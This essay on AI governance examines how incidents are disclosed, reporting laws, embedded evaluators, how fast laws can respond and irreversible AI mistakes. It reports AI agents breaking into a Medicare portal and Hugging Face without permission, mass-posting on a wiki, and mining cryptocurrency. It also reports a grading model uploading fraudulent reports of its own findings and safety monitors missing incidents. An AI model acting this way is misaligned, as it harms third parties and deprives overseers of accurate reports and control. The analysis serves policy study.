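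Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company contacted the police, named none of the organisations involved. Anthropic said that the organisations had asked not to be named and that naming them might expose weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. If the police had not chosen to identify themselves, the public would have known only that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on an unidentified website.

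### Reporters, insiders and customers

Reporters cannot force a company to disclose anything, but they can embarrass it for staying silent. OpenAI's agents had also written roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks and kept them hidden while dealing with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

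After the press coverage, OpenAI said that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such incidents. In mid-September it disclosed six more (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*), and a month later its public list had 19. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI did not find or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI might have published such a list anyway, but the timing suggests that the press coverage led it to do so sooner.

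A wiki is public, so an outsider could come across the posts. Reporters usually need an insider to learn about misbehaviour in a private test. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) now allows anonymous reports and forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. That may help a worried engineer reach senior managers, who can still decide to do nothing.

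Customers can punish a company by leaving if they know about the fault and have a better alternative. They have less reason to leave when the fault harms someone else. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police suffered from tests unrelated to any product they had bought, and they had no contract to cancel. Investors may care more if they expect lawsuits or fines, so market pressure depends partly on courts and regulators.

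### How Character.AI changed

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, is the clearest case of outside pressure changing an AI company's conduct. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and her case drew wide coverage. More families sued, and the attorney general of Texas opened an investigation in December. The company introduced a separate model for teenagers and then tools for parents.

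In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected children. In October Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, citing news reports and questions from regulators. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

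Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two state attorneys general then objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December a buyer bid more than $32 million for the platform. Character.AI's announcement of the auction says the buyer will receive user data but not the accounts or data of under-18s. A court must still approve the sale.

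The lawsuits led to press coverage, the coverage drew officials' attention, and the company responded to all three, so it is hard to say which kind of pressure mattered most. Still, the company restricted teenagers' chats 13 months after Garcia sued and 21 months after her son died, much faster than the Post Office corrected Horizon.

Several features of the case made correction easier. Garcia could read her son's conversations, so she had evidence that did not depend on the company. Voters of every party sympathise with a grieving parent, and attorneys general in most states are elected. Character.AI was also small. A company with billions in revenue could pay similar settlements and carry on. Settling before trial may also keep internal records from coming out in court.

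The staff of a government website that an AI agent entered without permission have none of Garcia's advantages. They may not notice anything wrong, and the developer holds the best evidence. Fifteen states did demand that OpenAI preserve its evidence about the break-in at Hugging Face, and California's attorney general is investigating, according to The Next Web. They could act because Hugging Face had discovered and announced the break-in.

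### What reporting laws require

Legislatures can require companies to report incidents that outsiders cannot see. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours.

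The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the incidents in the table, so most of them probably fell outside the law.

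Even a wider definition in SB 53 would have helped Australia only a little. If it had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by about 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. The report would have gone to California officials, who must keep such reports out of public records. The state will publish only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

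New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, cuts the deadline to 72 hours and creates an office to oversee developers. A shorter deadline helps once a company knows what happened, but in several of these cases most of the delay came before that. A deadline that runs from discovery may even give a company a reason not to look hard for problems. Legislators could weaken that incentive by also requiring companies to monitor their agents and keep the records.

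SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They may go to the state attorney general or federal authorities if they reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general protection for employees who report illegal conduct, which offers little help when the worrying conduct is legal.

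OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to The Next Web, the code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities and need not become public. Thousands of strange posts on a disused wiki fit neither category well, which supports OpenAI's claim that the standards were unclear. But unclear standards would not explain why the company waited four weeks to tell Australia about a breach of a government system.

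Besides receiving reports, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August article in The Next Web. The Commission could fine a company with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion, whereas SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

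The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to Reuters, citing Bloomberg. The investigations would test whether the law covers what companies do before they release a model. Some lawyers think it does not, because the law exempts research (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). If they are right, the Commission's largest fines would not apply to the activity that caused most of these incidents.

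### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had made by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
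|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

Approval before release seems the strictest of these measures, but it would have been poorly suited to preventing the incidents of 2026. The agents that entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI, and some of the models were never meant for public release. An official who first saw a model when the company applied to release it would have been too late. Evaluators inside the company could have seen the warning signs in May if they had had access to the right records and known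 what to look for.

Liability would also help. Depending on how Congress wrote the rule, Services Australia could claim its costs from OpenAI without proving that the company had been careless. OpenAI would then have a financial reason to prevent such breaches, but it might also have a reason to keep quiet about them, so liability works better alongside a duty to report.

All three proposals share a possible weakness. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, so a regulator inside it could face the same conflict of interest that the Fukushima inquiry found at Japan's nuclear regulator. Congress could reduce the conflict by giving the regulator its own budget and a director whom the commerce secretary cannot easily dismiss.

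### Outsiders inside the companies

Two companies have given some outside evaluators access. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. *An update on independent evaluators* says that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that these evaluators work within agreed limits and publish independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

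These arrangements deal directly with the problem of noticing, and may also uncover faults that a company's automated checks miss. Forlini reports that an OpenAI model used for grading did not consistently flag an agent that had taken hospital data without permission. In October another grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. Anthropic reported in its September assessment that a new monitor for reviewing past runs would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents, because the monitor concluded from the model's stated reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A human outsider could also be fooled, but has less reason than the company's staff to accept a reassuring explanation.

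The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority, however. Bank examiners have a legal right to inspect a bank, and their agency can order the bank to change its conduct. METR has access because Anthropic invited it. The agreement for METR's investigation of the cybersecurity incidents ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed. An evaluator that needs access to do its work may hesitate to embarrass the company that grants it, even if nobody threatens to withdraw that access.

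Redaction can legitimately protect a customer's private data or hide a weakness that criminals could exploit. But the company also decides what counts as confidential, and information that would embarrass it is often commercially sensitive too. Readers would be better protected if evaluators had to mark every redaction and could appeal to a judge or regulator who had seen the full text.

Government testers have a different advantage, since their pay does not depend on the company. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's testing. The institute's report did not depend on Anthropic finding the incident first.

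### What Chinese developers have disclosed

China has disclosed much less about its own AI incidents, and there appears to be no Chinese counterpart to OpenAI's public list. However, in a paper posted at the end of December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba reported that an agent in training had used their computers to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The cloud service's security system had alerted them. They described the incident openly as a research problem, which allowed outsiders to learn from it.

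Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours, a much shorter deadline than California or the EU's code sets. The rules don't require the authorities to publish what they learn, but the authorities sometimes warn the public about security problems. The industry ministry did so in February 2026, when many people had set up OpenClaw, an AI agent by an Austrian developer, without adequate protection. However, a ministry can publicise faults in a foreign product more easily than faults in a national champion's product.

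The lack of reports is very weak evidence that Chinese agents behave better. Suppose that a company is as likely as not to have had a serious incident, and that companies in its position keep quiet about 80% of such incidents. After hearing nothing, the chance that it has had one is:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%

So silence lowers the chance only from 50% to 44%. The figures are illustrative, and Chinese developers may have had fewer incidents if their models are less capable or they run fewer risky tests. But Anthropic did not know about its own incidents until it searched for them, so a developer that has never searched could honestly say it had found nothing.

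The democracies do better on disclosure in this comparison, but only partly because of their laws. American companies mostly published their incidents without a clear legal duty to, in countries where reporters, prosecutors and foreign prime ministers could cause them problems if they were caught hiding something. A Chinese company has more to fear from embarrassing its government. Chinese regulators may know more about its failures than the public does, and could correct some of those failures privately, as Soviet engineers did with their reactors.

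### Is private power meant to escape?

Some critics think these gaps are a normal result of how the law treats companies. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that much of what companies do to escape accountability is lawful. Companies can move activities across borders, while each regulator's authority ends at its own border. They can keep their methods hidden as trade secrets. Governments buy their products, sometimes to watch their own citizens, so they also have reasons to keep the details secret.

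The Medicare case fits this account fairly well. An American company's agent entered an Australian government system, and the prime minister's main recourse was to complain to the company's chief executive. Australia plans its own AI safety law for 2027, but it will still need a way to enforce that law against a company whose staff and computers are mostly abroad.

Veitch goes further and argues that autonomous AI is moving beyond the law altogether. He thinks it makes no sense to call a software agent's decisions legal or illegal, because the agent is not a legal person, and that neither democracies nor autocracies will be able to hold this power to account. This part of the argument is much weaker. A dog is not a legal person either, but courts can make its owner pay when it bites someone. Garcia's lawyers did not have to show that a chatbot had broken the law, because they sued the people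 and companies behind it. Liability is hard to assign when nobody can tell who was running an agent, but that was not the problem in Australia or Philadelphia.

Autocracies can also restrain private companies. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling about $37 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to begin and less than two weeks after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. There were reasonable worries about Ant's lending. But a government that can restrain a company so quickly can do it to silence a critic as well as to correct a mistake, and outsiders may be unable to tell why it acted.

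Democracies keep some distance between the state and private companies partly because a government that could dismiss an AI company's directors at will could also make the company hide the government's failures or help monitor its opponents. Legislatures decide how large that distance is. They created limited companies and legal protection for trade secrets, and they have already put resident inspectors in banks and nuclear plants. Veitch could answer that wealthy companies influence the legislatures that would have to act. His objection would then be about political will, which the Character.AI case suggests is easier to find when the victims are visible.

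*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes bringing democracy directly into the companies' decisions and describes six levels of democratic control. At level 0, the company decides alone. At level 1, it consults a representative group of citizens but may ignore them. At level 2, the citizens' decision takes effect unless the company vetoes it by a procedure set in advance. From level 3, the decision binds the company. At level 4, certain events trigger a binding process automatically, and at level 5, a democratic system with its own checks and balances also controls when and how these processes happen.

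Anthropic has tried a process near the bottom of this scale. It asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and judge principles for a model, used the results to train a research model, and later used one of the principles for a model it released. Anthropic chose the question and could reject the answer. Ovadya and colleagues accept that companies would have to bind themselves, legally or technically, to reach the higher levels, and that a badly informed panel could then bind a company to a poor decision.

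A citizens' panel could reasonably decide how much risk a company may impose on strangers during its tests, a question on which engineers have no special authority. The panel would be much less help in finding out what happened during those tests. At level 4, a company might promise that any serious incident would automatically convene a panel with the power to suspend testing. In the Medicare case, that panel could not have met before August, because OpenAI did not find the incident until then.

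## Is democratic feedback fast enough for AI?

Correction can fail even when every step works, because the steps may take too long. The time people need to notice a mistake, disclose it, decide what to do about it and act has to add up to less than the correction window, W:

t(notice) + t(disclose) + t(decide) + t(act) < W

In a hypothetical example, people take three months to notice a fault in an AI system and two more to disclose it. An inquiry takes seven months, and passing and implementing a law takes another 18. The total is 30 months, which is quick compared with Horizon or leaded petrol. But if an AI capability doubles every six months, it doubles five times in that period, reaching 32 times its original level.

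The law can still be useful despite the growth in AI capabilities. If a hospital's AI system ranks patients unfairly, stopping it in month 30 still helps every later patient, however capable newer models are by then. Growth matters more when newer models have the same fault and can do more damage because of it, or when the law describes systems that nobody uses any more.

The steps can also overlap. British officials banned milk from around Windscale within days of the fire, long before anyone had explained it. A regulator that suspended the hospital's system in month five would likewise stop most of the harm while the inquiry continued. The permanent rule takes 30 months, but a temporary halt can come much sooner if somebody has the power to order one.

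### How fast does AI improve?

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, times human experts on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the 50% time horizon. In January 2026 METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 130.8 days since 2023, and every 196.5 days over the whole record, which begins in 2019. Thirty months is about 913 days, so the growth during the invented example would be:

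2^(913/130.8) ≈ 126 at the recent pace

2^(913/196.5) ≈ 25 at the long-run pace

The choice of trend therefore changes the answer fivefold, and the starting point is uncertain too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon started at 12 hours and grew at the recent pace for 30 months, it would reach tasks that take a person about nine months of full-time work. At the long-run pace, it would reach tasks that take under two months.

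The time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether the agent has succeeded. METR warned in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its test set contained too few tasks that hard.

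METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially but that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement. The gap between tests and ordinary work may be large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with company data on real internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

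A 126-fold rise in task length does mean that a rule written for what agents could do in one year may fit badly two or three years later, though it does not mean 126 times as much harm. A bad fit is especially likely in cybersecurity, where breaking into a well-defended system is a long task.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those that had broken into Hugging Face could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's guess, and his company competes with the one whose agents misbehaved. If he is even roughly right, a 30-month correction would arrive at least a year and a half late.

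### How long laws take

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. How quickly institutions have acted varies a good deal from place to place.

| Rules | First draft | Start | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 51 months, or 63 to enforcement |
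| EU AI Act, most high-risk uses, such as hiring | April 2021 | December 2027, after a postponement | 79 months |
| California's SB 53 | February 2024, counting an earlier bill | January 2026 | 23 months |
| China's rules on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, which ended in December 2023. The slow process had one advantage, since a law passed in 2022 would have needed amending almost at once.

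The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards for companies were late. Companies had also lobbied for more time. EU legislators agreed to the postponement in 2026, and the rules for AI built into products such as machinery will not apply until August 2028. The delay may have corrected an unworkable timetable, but job applicants will wait longer for protection.

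European regulators could use existing law to act on some AI problems before the AI Act. On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy. OpenAI restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The authority had used a general privacy law that had applied since 2018, though that law could not address every kind of AI fault.

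California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and asked a panel of experts for advice. The legislature drew on the panel's work to write SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto. The process took nearly two years in a state where one party held the governorship and large majorities in both chambers, so partisan deadlock cannot explain the delay.

Federal law is further behind public opinion. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled under Republicans, who have followed President Trump in resisting it. Democrats take control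 of both chambers in January 2027, but Trump could veto their bills, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Legislators' failure to obey voters does not fully explain the gap. A legislator cannot tell from the opinion "too fast" which bill to support, and someone may hold that opinion without caring enough to change their vote. Even if Congress agreed quickly, most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after passage, according to Transformer. If the bill passed in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028.

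### China's faster rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, took public comments for a month and put the final version into force on 15 August, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. It has issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content, so it can revise one set without changing the others. Officials can fill in details through technical standards. A democracy could copy much of this by letting a regulator write detailed rules under a broad law.

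The 2023 rules also changed between the draft and the final version. The draft made companies responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, which nobody knew how to guarantee, and gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. Companies and legal scholars objected. The final rules required effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted models that companies did not offer to the public.

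This was real correction, and it took about three months. But the requirement to uphold "core socialist values" survived, and calling that a mistake was far riskier for a Chinese scholar than complaining about training data. The speed helped fix the parts of the rules that people could safely criticise. A government can also impose a bad rule as quickly as a good one, and may then be slow to drop it, as China was with zero-COVID.

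### Collingridge's dilemma

Faster legislation would help less if nobody yet knew what to legislate about. The British academic David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to tell what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

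Leaded petrol fits this description well, since car makers had designed engines around the fuel by the time governments accepted the evidence against it. Similarly, an insurer might replace the staff who assess claims with an AI system. If auditors find two years later that the system rejects valid claims, the insurer cannot simply switch it off, because the company has hardly anyone left who can assess claims. In the timing condition, W began to shrink when the insurer dismissed its staff, well before anyone noticed the fault.

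Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. Influenced by Popper's fallibilism, he recommended choosing technologies and designs that are easy to change, so that mistakes do less harm once discovered. The insurer could keep a small team assessing some claims by hand, which would also reveal where the system went wrong, and it could insist on a contract it can end at a month's notice. But the team would look like waste in every year that the system worked well, so competition would push insurers to get rid of it.

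The dilemma doesn't always hold. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in fridges and spray cans could damage the ozone layer, and governments found the gases easier to restrict in 1987, when manufacturers could see that substitutes were possible.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI helps to build better AI, the correction window may shrink faster than past trends suggest. If the doubling time in the invented example fell from six months to three, the capability would grow 1,024-fold in 30 months instead of 32-fold.

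OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. Performance varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

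Partial automation can speed up research without replacing researchers. If AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would take 54% as long, so research would go about 1.9 times as fast. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI's 46% figure covers tasks of one length that staff chose to hand over to AI, and checking an agent's work takes time.

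METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal evidence, reached a similar figure by other means. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason to withhold it, but without it legislators cannot check for themselves how much time they have.

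In a more demanding test, the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents handled the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected the results.

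These findings are compatible, because an agent that runs experiments and fixes code can make a team faster even if it rarely has a good idea of its own. There is good evidence that AI already speeds up research, and weaker evidence that it could soon do all of it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that even full automation would not guarantee runaway progress, because researchers might run short of computing power for experiments. He still thinks METR's findings make runaway progress somewhat more likely.

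In August 2026, the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace all of a company's human researchers before 2029. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought this would probably happen in 2027. Forecasts that shift this much after one report are a poor basis for a precise deadline, but they are a reason not to count on democracies having a long time to respond.

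AI could also speed up correction, for example by searching a company's records for signs of misbehaviour. At present it seems to help builders more than overseers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. AI also can't shorten the time legislators need to persuade one another.

### Acting before a law is ready

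Governments can respond faster to a problem if they don't have to create a regulator first. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later, partly because, it said, the company had not at first shown officials all of the video. The department already had the power to issue and withdraw the permits. No American regulator has the same power over a company's internal tests of an AI agent. Even where a regulator exists, it may fail to act, as at Fukushima.

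Triggers set in advance can be faster still. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7%, except near the end of the day. This happened four times in March 2020, though nobody had needed to foresee a pandemic when writing the rule. A similar rule for AI could suspend a class of tests whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to the internet, until an outside evaluator has examined the case. OpenAI staff saw such access in late May 2026, so a working trigger could have stopped those tests before the break-ins at the Medicare portal in June and at Hugging Face in July. But the trigger would have depended on those staff reporting what they saw, and engineers would be tempted to bypass one that went off too often.

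It is harder to base a trigger on how capable a model is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A threshold set at a 100-hour time horizon, for example, would be of little use if testers could not tell 50 hours from 200.

Emergency powers let a government act on dangers that no rule covers, but their history in democracies shows that acting quickly can create new mistakes. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NSA later used one section of it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. That section had an expiry date, but Congress kept renewing it before a leak in 2013 revealed the programme to the public. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. An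 expiry date gives critics a set time to object, but it only helps if they know what the government is doing.

An emergency power over AI would need the same caution. An official who could shut down any model at once might stop a dangerous one or punish a company whose model criticised the president. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases and training runs through a defined process, so that officials do not decide arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable while the science of assessing these risks is so immature. If so, one safeguard would be to publish each order and let it lapse after a few weeks unless a court had reviewed it.

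### How much time does slowing down buy?

The remaining option is to make W longer by developing AI more slowly, which some of the people building it now favour. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by companies and mandatory safety rules.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American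 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A six-week delay can therefore be expensive for one company and still give legislators almost no extra time. That is a fair criticism of the delay as a way to give politics more time, but Anthropic mainly meant it to make one model safer. Whether it worked will depend on what the company fixed by January.

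Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. The table gives two sets of estimates of what these waiting periods would achieve if companies kept to them throughout the period of fast progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two sets are not independent.

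| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks (Lifland) | About 4 weeks (Lifland) | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days (Lifland) | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days (Lifland) | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |

Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human. A wait applies to each new AI model in turn, so it can delay later milestones by more than its own length. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All of these figures come from a forecasting model of events that have never happened, and the AI Futures Project, which favours a pause, describes its estimates as very uncertain.

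Even so, 126 days is only about a seventh of the 30 months in the invented example, and much less than the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

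A short wait is more useful if people can act during it. Sixty days is too short to pass a new law, but it could be long enough for embedded evaluators to examine a model and for a standing regulator to suspend its use. Those institutions would have to exist before the wait began. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

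## What if an AI mistake cannot be reversed?

Passing laws faster and developing AI more slowly can both help people correct an AI mistake in time, but neither helps once the mistake is permanent. People learn by trial and error only if someone survives the error, works out what went wrong and can try again. Tocqueville accepted this, since he thought the Americans were free to make mistakes only if they could survive their bad laws.

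A society can learn from a mistake that kills people, as long as others survive to correct it. Investigators learn from fatal plane crashes, for example, and this makes later passengers safer. Trial and error fails when a mistake also kills the people who would have learned from it, or takes away their power to act.

### How a mistake becomes permanent

Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. A lasting loss of control over AI could be just as final even if people survived, because they could not switch the systems off or retrain them, however well they understood what had gone wrong.

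A seizure of power can also destroy the means of correcting it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026) describes a similar failure in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. In 1982 NASA engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another one. A group that used AI to take over a government could likewise shut down the courts, newspapers and elections that might have removed it. Dictatorships do sometimes fall, often because soldiers stop defending them, as Romania's army did in 1989. If AI systems did the soldiers' work, a dictator would have much less to fear from a mutiny.

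Nobody can take back published knowledge either. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice. They accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. Their research soon appeared in the open scientific literature. Scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier.

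Research on a dangerous pathogen cannot be withdrawn once it is published, but the harm need not be permanent, because people can develop better vaccines. Similarly, a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, but others can fix the software that criminals would use the model to attack. These cases complicate the error-correction argument because the free exchange of findings, which normally exposes mistakes, causes the harm.

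Dependence on AI is a matter of degree. An insurer that has dismissed its claims staff can train new ones, at some expense. If every insurer has done the same and the experienced staff have retired, nobody may be left to train replacements. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a distinction between "decisive" catastrophes, such as an AI takeover, and "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken a society's institutions. They consider gradual harms very serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. With such harms, there is also no obvious point at which critics have their last chance to demand a halt.

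### One chance to get it right

Bostrom calls a risk "endurable" if its victims can recover from it and "terminal" if it destroys or permanently cripples them. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole. By this definition, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable for humanity, though terminal for many of its victims.

Bostrom argues against relying on trial and error to manage existential risks. Societies have gradually learned to cope with earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents, which have happened many times. But they have no practice with existential disasters and would not get a second attempt after one. He concludes that people must foresee these dangers and pay to prevent them before they have hurt anyone. He adds that markets may supply too little protection, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid.

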